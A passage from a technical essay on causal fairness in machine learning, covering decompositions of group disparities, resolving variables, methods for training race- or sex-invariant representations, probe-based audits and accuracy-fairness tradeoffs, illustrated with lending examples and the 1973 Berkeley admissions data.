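The first bracket is the direct effect. The second is an indirect effect measured with the encoder receiving A = 1.

The lender can feed its own encoder any combination of race and savings, even though no experiment on applicants can produce someone of one race with the savings they would have had as another. If M includes every input other than race, the lender therefore needs to know only how M is distributed under each intervention.

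Separating the paths through individual features is harder. To find the approval rate when A = 1 acts only through income, the lender must know how people's incomes under A = 1 pair with their own rents under A = 0. The average of X1 − X2 does not depend on this pairing, but the share of applicants above a threshold does. If income also influences rent, the lender must decide whether to count that influence in the income path or the rent path, and data may not be enough to measure the two separately.

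### Splitting an observed gap

An observed gap between groups may also include confounding. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published a formula that splits such a gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. *Causal Fairness Analysis*, by Bareinboim and Drago Plečko, developed the approach further. The approach moves from one group to the other in three steps, changing one thing at a time.

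In the lender's original figures, the district of birth influences both race and income. Suppose the head approves 20% of low-income applicants and 70% of high-income applicants, then lowers the chance of approval by 10 percentage points for everyone with A = 1.

| Applicants | Race used by the head | High income | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, as they are | 0 | 64% | 52% |
| A = 1, if their race had been 0 | 0 | 46% | 43% |
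| A = 1, with their actual incomes | 0 | 36% | 38% |
| A = 1, as they are | 1 | 36% | 28% |

The fall from 52% to 43% is the spurious part of the gap. Both groups are under the same intervention here, so the difference reflects their different districts of birth. The fall from 43% to 38% is the indirect effect through income, and the fall from 38% to 28% is the direct effect. The three falls add up to the observed gap of 24 points.

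The lender controls the direct effect. Suppose it replaces the 10-point penalty with another adjustment and leaves everything else unchanged. In percentage points, the parts become:

| Adjustment for A = 1 | Spurious | Indirect | Direct | Total effect | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | −5 | −10 | −15 | −24 |
| 0 | −9 | −5 | 0 | −5 | −14 |
| +5 | −9 | −5 | +5 | 0 | −9 |
| +14 | −9 | −5 | +14 | +9 | 0 |

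Ignoring race removes the direct effect, adding 5 points removes the total effect, and adding 14 points makes approval independent of race. No single adjustment achieves any two of these results. Without the confounding, the same adjustment would remove the total effect and make approval independent of race, but ignoring race would still leave the indirect effect.

### The Berkeley admissions data

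Requiring a zero total effect can be too weak, because a zero total effect can hide a direct effect. It can also be too demanding, because someone might think it acceptable for the attribute to influence the decision through certain variables and see no reason to cancel that influence.

The standard example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. These are the figures for the six largest departments in 1973:

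| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments, although the overall gap of 14 percentage points in favour of men looks like discrimination. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, while only 7% of the women did.

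Suppose for now that no common cause links sex, department and admission. If women had faced the men's admission rates in the departments they chose, 30.2% would have been admitted. Department choice then accounts for the whole gap, and the direct effect of being a woman is an advantage of 0.1 points. If we instead keep the men's choices of department and apply the women's admission rates, 51.6% would have been admitted, compared with the men's actual 44.5%. The direct effect is then an advantage of 7.1 points, and the indirect effect is a disadvantage of 21.3 points. The two answers differ mainly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate than men but received only 6% of the women's applications, compared with 31% of the men's.

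Under either calculation, the average direct effect does not disadvantage women. To bring the total effect to zero without changing where people applied, Berkeley would have had to favour women within departments much more than it did. Anyone who regards choosing a competitive department as the applicant's own decision would probably object.

### Resolving variables and proxies

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) calls department choice a resolving variable if we accept sex's influence on it as non-discriminatory. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if some causal path runs from the sensitive attribute to the predictor without passing through a resolving variable. The paper calls this the skeptic viewpoint, because every path is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it.

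They also define the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, which accepts every path except those that pass through a proxy. A proxy is a variable influenced by the attribute that should not affect the prediction, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home. A predictor Ŷ has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy Q if

P(Ŷ | do(Q = q)) = P(Ŷ | do(Q = q′)) for all q and q′.

This is interventional invariance again, with the proxy in place of the sensitive attribute. Leaving the proxy out of the predictor is enough if the proxy influences none of the features the predictor uses. Otherwise, the predictor has to cancel the proxy's influence through those features.

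For instance, let Q measure how strongly a person's name suggests membership of group 1, and let X be a landlord's rating, which responds to the name:

- Q = A + N_Q
- X = 2A + Q + N_X

If we set Q to any value q, X − Q still equals 2A + N_X. A predictor that uses only X − Q therefore has no proxy discrimination, although race still affects its predictions through the term 2A.

Finding the right amount to subtract requires a causal model. A lender might instead regress X on Q and keep the part of X that Q does not predict. If A takes its two values with equal probability and Q has a variance of 1, the regression slope is 1.5 rather than 1, because race influences both variables. Raising Q by one unit then lowers the residual X − 1.5Q by half a unit. Kilbertus and colleagues give this kind of confounding as a reason not to treat such residuals as a "fair representation" by default.

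### Holding the permitted influences fixed

Let R now stand for the resolving variables. The amended requirement is that Z be invariant to race while we hold R at any fixed value r:

P(Z | do(A = a, R = r)) = P(Z | do(A = a′, R = r)) for all a, a′ and r.

Zuo and colleagues used a criterion of the same form for predictions, with "admissible" attributes in the role of R. At Berkeley, it would require a man and a woman to have the same chance of admission if we assigned both to the same department. Sex could still affect admission by influencing which department people apply to.

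Kilbertus and colleagues use a slightly different intervention. They replace the resolving variable R with a random draw from its overall distribution, then require the prediction to have the same distribution under every value of the attribute. Effects at different values of R can therefore cancel. Suppose one department admits 80% of men and 20% of women, another does the reverse, and each receives half of all applications. Randomly assigning applicants to departments would give men and women the same 50% chance of admission, but within each department their chances would differ by 60 percentage points.

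Neither version prevents different paths from cancelling at a fixed value of R. In a linear example from Kilbertus and colleagues, rewritten in the notation used here, race influences both R and another feature X:

- R = α_R A + N_R
- X = α_X A + βR + N_X
- Z = λ_R R + λ_X X + λ_A A

With R held at r, the terms containing A add up to (λ_X α_X + λ_A)A. The requirement therefore holds if λ_A = −λ_X α_X, the same formula as in the savings example. Even then, two people with the same R and X but different races get different values of Z. The direct arrow from A to Z still counts as unresolved discrimination, which by definition includes any unblocked path, even if its effect is canceled by another.

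If the encoder does not receive race, λ_A is zero. As long as race affects X directly, the only remaining solution is λ_X = 0, so the encoder cannot use X. This also removes the permitted influence of race on X through R. A lender that cannot use race therefore loses information that the amended requirement was meant to preserve. Plečko and Meinshausen's data adaptation method, which also lets the user name resolving variables, changes the data instead.

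We can test the requirement by checking whether Z is independent of A among people with the same R, if no common cause or selection links A or R to Z and every combination of A and R occurs in the data. The first condition fails at the imaginary college described earlier, where qualifications influence both the choice of department and admission, so the test would wrongly find discrimination against women.

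### Who chooses the resolving variables

Data can show how strongly sex influences department choice and how strongly department choice influences admission, but not whether it is acceptable for sex to influence admission in this way. Two people could agree on every equation in the causal model, and therefore on the result of every possible experiment, and still disagree about this.

Bickel and colleagues found the admissions committees broadly fair, but wrote that upbringing and schooling steered women towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. A committee that judges only its own conduct might therefore treat department choice as a resolving variable, while someone who judges the whole education system might not.

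The choice of R can by itself determine whether Z counts as non-discriminatory. If R is empty, the amended requirement is the same as the original one, that race have no total effect on Z. If R contains every feature that the encoder uses apart from race, the requirement is only that Z not change with race when those features are held fixed. The lender could then comply by deleting the race column, no matter how much the remaining features reflect discrimination elsewhere.

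The lender should therefore not be the only one to choose R, since it benefits from declaring every useful predictor acceptable. Predictive power is not a sufficient reason to accept a variable. A low income may predict default equally well whether it results from a choice to work fewer hours or from an employer's discrimination. If both influence income, treating income as a resolving variable means accepting both. Separating them requires data that distinguish the two causes and a judgement about each path. Kilbertus and colleagues consider such path-by-path judgements tedious in practice.

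In disparate-impact law, legislatures, regulators and courts make part of this choice when they decide what counts as business necessity. The Justice Department opinion would let employers justify aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores by showing that they are reasonable, useful or help to serve a valid business purpose. According to the National Law Review article, New York law requires employers to show that a practice with a disparate impact is job-related and necessary, and even then workers can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. An employer could therefore treat the same test score as resolving under the federal opinion but not under New York law.

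Even after R is chosen, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two situations that Hardt and colleagues had used to show the limits of oblivious tests, which use only the joint distribution. In the first, race, A, influences a feature X1, and the most accurate predictor uses X1. In the second, X1 is the sum of A and another feature, X2, and the most accurate predictor adds A to X2. The two predictors give identical scores for every person in the data. If X1 is resolving, only the predictor that adds race directly exhibits unresolved discrimination.

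## Learning an invariant representation

The lender has to train an encoder to obtain an invariant representation, and methods for doing so differ mainly in how much causal knowledge they use. Some need only each applicant's race, and train the encoder to make the representation statistically independent of it. Others use a complete causal model to compute what an applicant's data would have been under another race. A few use a partly known causal graph or data from actual interventions.

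### Methods that need only group labels

In adversarial training, which Edwards and Storkey brought to fair representations, a second network tries to recover A from Z while the encoder tries to stop it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe a common way to train both networks at once. Let L_Y be the head's error in predicting the outcome and L_A the adversary's error in predicting A. Then:

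- the adversary minimizes L_A
- the encoder and the head minimize L_Y − λL_A

The weight λ sets how much accuracy can be lost to hide A. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary passes Z forward unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ, so the encoder learns to hinder the adversary's prediction of A instead of helping it.

If L_A is the usual cross-entropy loss, the best possible adversary has an average loss of H(A | Z), the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing Z. This never exceeds H(A), the uncertainty before seeing Z, and equals it only if Z ⊥ A. Against this adversary, the encoder can therefore maximize L_A only by making Z independent of A. Real adversaries are imperfect and have a higher loss, so L_A can be high while Z still reveals A.

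Distribution matching replaces the adversary with a formula for the distance between the groups' codes. Maximum mean discrepancy, for instance, uses a function k that scores how similar two codes are:

MMD² = E[k(Z₀, Z₀′)] + E[k(Z₁, Z₁′)] − 2E[k(Z₀, Z₁)].

Here Z₀ and Z₀′ are the codes of two random people with A = 0, and Z₁ and Z₁′ are the codes of two random people with A = 1. The distance is small when codes from different groups are about as similar as codes from the same group.

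*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure that also works with more than two groups. It splits the encoder's output into a "Fair Space", which the head receives, and a "Sensitive Space", which it does not. Training reduces the Fair Space's dependence on A and increases the Sensitive Space's, so that the encoder can keep information about A without passing it to the head. The paper's theorem bounds the gap between the groups' average scores, but only for linear heads.

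These methods give Z ⊥ A if the adversary is perfect or the distance is exactly zero. This independence means that A has zero total effect on Z only if A is unconfounded, even for the method that looks as if it performs interventions.

### Imitating an intervention with two batches

Chevalley and colleagues start from the fact that an invariant representation has the same distribution under every lottery that assigns A. Each training step imitates two such lotteries:

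1. Draw the same number of people from each group.
2. For each group, choose a random cut-off. Put the people before it in batch 1 and the rest in batch 2.
3. Encode both batches.
4. Measure the distance between the two sets of codes, for instance with MMD.
5. Multiply this distance by λ and add it to the prediction loss.

Suppose two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, each supply 100 people. If batch 1 receives 75 people with A = 0 and 25 with A = 1, batch 2 receives the remaining 25 with A = 0 and 75 with A = 1. Batch 1 represents a lottery that assigns A = 1 with probability 25%, and batch 2 represents one that assigns it with probability 75%. The next step uses new cut-offs because comparing only two lotteries can miss an effect when there are three or more groups.

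The method needs one comparison per step regardless of the number of groups, whereas matching every pair among ten groups takes 45. Chevalley and colleagues also expect it to balance invariance and accuracy better, because mixtures of groups differ less than the groups themselves, which makes the penalty weaker.

A real lottery would change people's race and leave their districts of birth alone. The algorithm cannot change anyone's race. It can only select more people who already have A = 1, and they bring their districts with them. In the earlier example, 20% of applicants with A = 0 and 80% of those with A = 1 come from district 1. The batches above would then draw 35% and 65% of their members from district 1, while either lottery would leave the share at 50%. This is what happens to the two encoders from that example:

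| Probability that Z = 1 | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Lottery, 25% A = 1 | Lottery, 75% A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 + 0.5C | 42.5% | 57.5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 − 0.3A + 0.5C | 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm penalizes the first encoder, which ignores race, but not the second, under which having A = 1 lowers an applicant's chance of Z = 1 by 30 percentage points. Chevalley and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a graph in which nothing causes A.

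If the files record the district, the lender can correct the comparison between groups by weighting the applicants. An applicant with A = 1 gets weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if they come from district 0 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if they come from district 1. For A = 0, the two weights are swapped. Both groups then have the same mix of districts as all applicants, so matching the weighted batches targets the total effect. This method applies the adjustment formula through a training penalty and requires the same assumptions as the formula.

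### A loss of accuracy that invariance did not require

Chevalley and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data that satisfy their assumptions. With A for the attribute and Y for the target, the equations are:

- Y and A are independent fair coins
- G1 = Y + N1
- G2 = 2Y + 2A + N2
- G3 = A + N3

The N's are independent standard normal noise variables. The encoder, a small network with one hidden layer, mapped G1, G2 and G3 to five numbers. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and fitted two linear classifiers to its output, one to predict A and the other to predict Y. They used 1,000 samples, 200 of them for testing.

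At the strongest penalty, λ = 10, the first classifier recovered A with 50% accuracy, which is chance, and the second predicted Y with only 54.2% accuracy. Chevalley and colleagues say they expected the low accuracy on Y because Y and A are "strongly correlated", so removing information about one removes information about the other. But Y and A are independent under their equations, as they state when they introduce the graph.

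Two simple representations do much better. G1 does not involve A, so it is invariant. Its average is 0 when Y = 0 and 1 when Y = 1, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Guessing Y = 1 whenever G1 exceeds 0.5 is right with probability Φ(0.5) ≈ 69%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The other two features can also help, because the effect of A cancels in

G2 − 2·G3 = 2Y + N2 − 2·N3.

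The averages of G2 − 2·G3 for the two values of Y are 2 apart, and its noise has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. For independent normal measurements, we can divide each squared separation by its variance and add the results. Using G1 and G2 − 2·G3 together gives 1/1 + 4/5 = 1.8, so the accuracy in predicting Y is Φ(√1.8 / 2) ≈ 75%. The pair depends only on Y and noise, so A has no effect on it for the population or for any individual.

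An encoder of this size can compute both numbers, and a linear classifier can combine them. The shortfall of about 20 points is unlikely to be chance, since the standard error with 200 test samples is about 3.5 points. The strong penalty may have made the encoder almost constant. Two finite batches from the same distribution differ somewhat unless every code is identical, so a heavy enough penalty can discourage all variation in Z, not only the variation due to A. Whatever the cause, this training run lost more accuracy than invariance required.

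### Methods that use a causal model

A causal model lets the lender correct each applicant's data for the effect of race. Plečko and Meinshausen do this by preserving people's ranks. In their example, sex affects education, and both affect salary. Suppose a woman with 14 years of education has more than 60% of women do, and a man needs 15 years to have more than 60% of men do. The method changes her 14 years to 15. If she earns more than 70% of women with 14 years of education, the method then gives her a salary higher than 70% of men with 15 years earn. It leaves men's data and any resolving variables unchanged, and adapts women's other variables downstream of sex in causal order.

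Plečko and Meinshausen prove two guarantees for heads that use the adapted data. When there are no resolving variables, they are:

| | Invariant for the population | Invariant for each individual |
|---|---|---|
| People would keep their rank | yes | yes |
| People would not keep their rank | yes | no |

The population guarantee holds because ranks have the same uniform distribution in both groups. Converting women's ranks into men's values therefore gives women the same distribution of data as men, regardless of what each woman would have earned as a man. The individual guarantee does depend on what she would have earned. A woman whose salary is in the 90th percentile among women, but would have been in the 10th among men if she were a man, gets a different adapted salary as a woman than she would as a man.

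The population guarantee is valuable because it holds even if people would not keep their rank, which no experiment can test. But the method also assumes that the causal graph is correct and that nothing confounds sex, and an error in either assumption can invalidate both guarantees.

Binary variables cause a further difficulty. If the method has to relabel some high earners with A = 0 as "low", as in the earlier income-band example, it picks them at random, because the lender cannot tell which of them would have had a low income under A = 1. Even if people keep their rank, invariance then holds only on average among people with the same race and income band, not for each person.

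Resolving variables can reintroduce the attribute's influence on predictions when a head is trained on unadapted outcomes. In a linear example from Plečko and Meinshausen, X is half a unit higher for people with A = 0, and the outcome Y is ½X plus noise. A resolving variable R depends on A but has no effect on Y. Adapting X removes the half-unit difference, but the recorded outcomes are still a quarter of a unit higher for people with A = 0. A head trained on those outcomes will use R to predict this difference, because R carries information about A. This does not violate the formal requirement, which holds R fixed. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore adapt the outcomes as well, so a data owner would have to ensure that outside firms train on the adapted outcomes.

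Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023), in *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, treat the groups symmetrically instead of converting one into the other. For each person, they:

1. infer the noise u from the person's data and the causal model
2. use u to compute what the data would have been in every other group
3. combine the actual and counterfactual data with a symmetric function, one that ignores the order of its inputs, such as the average
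4. return this combination together with u.

The earlier applicant with A = 1 earns 45 but would have earned 55 with A = 0, so the average is 50. If their race had been different, 55 would have been the actual income and 45 the counterfactual one, and the average would still be 50. The same argument applies to any symmetric function, so every head on this representation is counterfactually fair if the causal model is correct.

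If the causal model is correct, u determines what a person's data would be in every group, and so determines the average. Since the representation already contains u, the average adds no information, though it may make prediction easier for the head. Zuo, Khalili and Zhang present the method as a way to use all the available features, including those downstream of A. The downstream features help because the causal model extracts u from them.

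It also depends more heavily on the model than rank preservation does. Suppose the lender wrongly assumes that race shifts everyone's income by the same amount, when incomes also vary more in one group. Removing the shift makes the groups' averages equal but not their spreads, so a head with a high threshold would still approve a larger share of the group with the wider spread, and even the population guarantee would fail.

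Generali Lince and colleagues (2026) correct an existing predictor. As described earlier, they hold a student's ability V fixed and redraw the luck in the student's coursework. Their correction finds the student's rank among students of the same gender and ability, then averages the scores at that rank for each gender, weighted by the size of each group. If, among students of a certain ability, the score at the 70th percentile is 14 for girls and 16 for boys, and the groups are equally large, every student of that ability and rank receives 15.

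This technique comes from optimal transport, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. If the original predictor is the most accurate possible, the corrected one has the smallest expected squared error of any predictor that is counterfactually fair in their sense.

Few students have exactly the same ability, so the method groups them into bands of similar ability. Narrow bands contain too few students to estimate ranks well, while wide bands mix students of different abilities. With the best width, the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students, so halving it takes about eight times as many students.

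The method needs no retraining and no recorded outcomes, so a lender could apply it to a score bought from another company. But it depends on the assumptions about ability described earlier. The guarantee covers the corrected score and anything computed from it alone, but not the predictor's original inputs.

### When the graph is only partly known

Few lenders could write down a full causal model. Algorithms can infer parts of a causal graph from data, but they leave the direction of some arrows unresolved because several graphs imply the same independences. For example, they cannot determine from data on income and savings alone which causes the other without further assumptions.

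The safest response is to use only variables that are not downstream of A in any graph that remains possible. In their work on interventional fairness, Zuo and colleagues instead penalize the difference between predictions under two interventions, as described earlier. To work out when the data determine this difference, they add the predictor to the partly directed graph, with an arrow from every other variable. They prove that the enlarged graph correctly represents the remaining possibilities, so existing rules for calculating causal effects apply to it. All this assumes no hidden common causes and no selection.

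In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) audit a classifier under many causal graphs instead of one. They repeatedly resample the data, infer the possible graphs each time, and measure how much the classifier's counterfactual scores vary between graphs. In a test on artificial data, requiring the sensitive attribute to come before the other variables reduced the average variance for a logistic regression from 0.0126 to 0.0006. Forbidding an arrow from the attribute to one of the features reduced it to 0.0001, but also lowered the measured discrimination. Close agreement between graphs may therefore reflect the auditor's assumptions rather than the data.

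*CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) does not need a causal graph, but the user must list which attributes may legitimately influence the decision and which may not. The method then alters the records so that race or sex is related to the outcome only through the legitimate attributes. In the paper's example of hiring for manual labour, it corrects biased hiring decisions but preserves how strength varies among men and women.

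The guarantee applies to a "reasonable classifier", one that closely reproduces the relationship between features and outcomes in its training data. It does not stop a buyer who wants to discriminate from writing a different rule.

Some attributes do not fit either list. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give the example of a zip code, which can indicate race but may also indicate that the town's main factory is about to close. They add an unobserved variable for the local economy, assume it is independent of race, and estimate it from the data. That assumption is doubtful if factories close more often in some racial groups' neighbourhoods.

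### Training on real interventions

Assigning A at random in part of the data would remove any confounding of A there. Matching the groups in that part would then target the total effect, even if the lender had recorded no confounders. Such data are usually scarce, and *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows that simply adding them to the training set may achieve little.

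The artificial data are points in the shape of a windmill. One hidden variable determines which blade a point lies on, and another determines its distance from the centre. In ordinary data the distance variable copies the blade variable, but in interventional data a coin flip sets the distance variable. A network trained on 39,600 ordinary and 400 interventional points identified the blade variable correctly for 99.97% of ordinary points but only 58.56% of interventional ones. It had apparently learned to rely on distance, which is easier to detect. Giving the two groups equal weight in training raised accuracy on interventional points to 68.65% but lowered it on ordinary points to 93.24%.

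Sreekumar and Boddeti's own method, RepLIn, also uses the fact that the intervention makes the two variables independent. The network learns a separate representation of each variable, and training penalizes any dependence between these representations on the interventional points. They report that this makes predictions on artificial data, photographs of faces and online comments more robust to interventions.

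### Checking the result

The usual check on a finished encoder is to train a new classifier, called a probe, to recover A from Z. A probe could itself be used as a head. By the earlier link between accuracy and approval gaps, if its average accuracy across the two groups is b, their approval rates would differ by 2b − 1. A successful probe therefore proves that some head can discriminate by that much, but if the probe fails, another head might still discriminate.

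The adversary used in training is a particularly unreliable probe. Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user, while hiding the author's race, gender or age. (They inferred race from dialect and location.) In each case the adversary ended up close to 50%, which is chance. They then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers of the same design on the same tweets:

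| Task and hidden attribute | New probe, ordinary encoder | New probe, adversarial encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For mentions and race, an accuracy of 63.1% means that some head could produce a gap of 26 percentage points. For gender and age, adversarial training removed very little. One likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains, whereas a new probe is trained on a fixed encoder. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the information completely. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which even logistic regression recovered considerable information after adversarial training.

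The kind of probe can matter even more. Shkabrii and colleagues tried to recover sex from the Fair Space of encoders built on a pretrained image model. Across four tasks, linear probes had balanced accuracies (accuracy averaged over the two sexes) of 50% to 64%, while small neural networks had 89% to 97%.

Another of their models predicts whether a face is attractive, and the positive prediction rate of its own head differed by 18 points between the sexes. A neural network recovered sex from the same Fair Space with a balanced accuracy of 94.5%, so a hostile buyer could produce a gap of 89 points. On the Adult income data, neural probes scored between 78.5% and 80.6% for all nine methods tested, including ordinary training with no fairness constraint. Some of these methods constrain only the predictions and were not designed to hide sex from the representation.

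These results cast doubt on checks that use only linear probes. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* uses such a check and reports that gradient reversal reduced the probe's AUC from 0.746 to 0.542. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Parikh and colleagues use five probes, including a gradient-boosted tree and three neural networks.

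A probe can recover the sensitive attribute even when the distance used in training is tiny. Suppose Z is a number between 0 and 1 whose third decimal is always even for one group and odd for the other. With a kernel that treats codes within about 0.1 of each other as similar, the measured distance between the groups will be almost zero, but a head that uses the third decimal can separate them perfectly. Rounding Z to two decimals would remove this difference. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran automated searches with 110,000 model fits to look for sensitive information in supposedly fair representations. They conclude that methods which neither add randomness nor round their output have serious trouble removing this information.

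If a data owner adds new noise each time a firm requests an applicant's representation, the firm can average many copies and recover much of what the noise hid. *FairNVT* (2026), which uses noise to hide sensitive attributes in image models, tests attackers who average up to 50 noisy copies. It also finds that probes with more layers recover more of the attribute than its standard probe does.

Probe accuracy can also mislead. In the version of Adult that Chevalley and colleagues used, always guessing the more common sex is right 67% of the time, and they treat a probe accuracy near or below this as a sign of fairness. Suppose that Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that women make up 49% of people with Z = 1 and 17% of people with Z = 0. The best guess is "man" in both cases, so no probe can exceed 67%. Yet a head that approves everyone with Z = 1 would approve 74% of women and 38% of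 men. Balanced accuracy would reveal the problem, since the best probe would score 68%, compared with 50% if Z were independent of sex.

Even a perfect probe with unlimited data would measure only how Z and A are related in the files. In the district example, it would score 65% on the encoder that ignores race and 50% on the encoder that lowers the chance of approval for everyone with A = 1. Weighting applicants so that both groups have the same mix of districts would reverse these scores, but would correct only for causes the lender had recorded. In the earlier example with Z = A xor U, the probe would score 50% with or without the weights, although race affects every applicant's Z.

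## What invariance costs in accuracy and in other fairness criteria

If the lender makes Z independent of race but the groups repay at different rates, no head that uses only Z can predict repayment perfectly. A short calculation gives the smallest possible error. Whether that error is a real loss depends on which population the lender measures it in.

### A lower bound on error

Let π_a be the share of group a who would repay, and e_a the head's error rate in that group. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that demographic parity implies

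e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

Within a group, the approval rate can differ from the repayment rate only because the head makes mistakes, so the difference is at most e_a. Under parity, both groups have the same approval rate r. Therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |r − π₀| + |r − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|.

If π₀ = 0.3 and π₁ = 0.5, the two error rates add up to at least 20 points, so one group has an error rate of at least 10%. The table shows the lowest possible errors at three approval rates:

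| Approval rate in both groups | Error, A = 0 | Error, A = 1 | Overall error if 90% of applicants have A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 0% | 18% |

A lender that cares only about overall error would choose the first row. All the mistakes would then fall on the smaller group, where the head would reject two in five of the people who would have repaid. Zhao and Gordon point out that overall error can be small even when a minority's error is large. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) gives a lower bound on overall error: the smaller group's share multiplied by the gap, or 0.1 × 20% = 2% here. For predictions of amounts, the bound uses a distance between the groups' outcome distributions instead of the gap.

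If parity is only approximate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least |π₀ − π₁| minus the gap in approval rates. For example, if |π₀ − π₁| is 0.20 and the representation's distributions in the two groups are at a total variation distance of 0.05, the error rates add up to at least 0.15.

The bound rules out perfect prediction, but parity may still cost nothing compared with the best prediction available. Suppose the lender knows only race and whether an applicant's credit record is strong or weak:

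| Credit record | Share of each group | Repay if A = 0 | Repay if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Weak | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The repayment rates are again 30% and 50%. A lender that approves anyone more likely than not to repay will approve exactly the people with strong records, whether or not it knows their race. The credit record is independent of race, so parity holds. The errors are 22% and 26%, well above the bound, and using race would not reduce them. Knowing race would still improve the estimated probabilities, which would matter to a lender that set interest rates by risk or required a 70% chance of repayment.

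### When the bound applies to causal invariance

The proof uses the approval rates of the observed groups, so it applies to interventional invariance only if race is unconfounded. Suppose instead that repayment depends on the district of birth and on luck, but not on race. A head that predicted every repayment correctly would be unaffected by race, yet it would approve 30% of one group and 50% of the other.

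The same proof works for the populations under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1). If race has no total effect on Z, the error rates in these two populations add up to at least

|P(Y = 1 | do(A = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(A = 0))|.

The bound for interventional invariance therefore depends on how much race itself changes repayment, while the bound for independence also depends on any difference in repayment due to confounding.

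*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) gives a related theorem for individuals. The best counterfactually fair predictor is less accurate than the best unrestricted predictor by an amount that depends on how the attribute affects the outcome. For instance, suppose that race is unconfounded, the groups are the same size, and having A = 1 raises everyone's chance of repaying by 20 percentage points. A forecast based only on the noise terms has to use the midpoint between each person's two chances, which is 10 points off for everyone and adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the mean squared error.

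### Independence against equalized odds

Under equalized odds, both groups have the same approval rate t among repayers and f among defaulters. Group a's overall approval rate is then π_a·t + (1 − π_a)·f, so the gap between the groups is

|π₀ − π₁| · |t − f|.

Parity makes this zero, so if the groups repay at different rates, t must equal f, and the head approves repayers and defaulters equally often. A useful head must therefore violate one of the two criteria. At the 40% approval rate in the first table, the head approves every repayer and one in seven defaulters in the first group, but only four in five repayers and no defaulters in the second.

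Parikh and colleagues measured this conflict in 1,860 training runs. Of these, 1,800 used five tabular datasets: Adult, a Dutch census, crime in US communities, credit in Taiwan, and COMPAS. The other 60 used chest X-rays to detect fluid in the lungs or an enlarged heart. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of invariance: independence, Z ⊥ A, and independence within outcome classes, the condition that guarantees equalized odds for every head. They varied the difference in outcome rates between groups in the tabular data by equalizing the rates in some runs and, in others, removing half or three-quarters of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate.

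These are the averages for the Dutch data with half of those examples removed. AUROC is another name for the AUC used earlier.

| | Ordinary training | Independence | Independence within outcome classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the outcome | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Best probe's AUROC for the attribute | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
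| Gap in how often positive predictions are correct | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.34 |

Independence almost removed the parity gap, but it increased the equalized-odds gap sixfold and made predictions much worse. Independence within outcome classes barely reduced accuracy but left most of the parity gap.

The Dutch data are one of the starker cases. Independence also increased the equalized-odds gap on Adult, the crime data and the Taiwanese data, but on COMPAS the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.11. On both X-ray tasks it fell by about half, while AUROC fell by only 0.01. The demographic-parity and equalized-odds gaps can shrink together when ordinary training leaves both large, although they cannot both reach zero. The X-ray representations were still far from independent of sex, since probes could predict it from them with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64.

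Parikh and colleagues report that none of their evaluations had a combined error below the bound. None could have, because the inequality holds for any finite set of predictions. How far the errors exceed the bound is more informative. On COMPAS with three-quarters of the positive examples removed from one group, the outcome rates differed by 35 percentage points. For the independent encoder, the bound was 0.31 and the error rates added up to 0.83. Most of that error must have other causes, such as features that predict reoffending poorly.

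### Is invariance undesirable?

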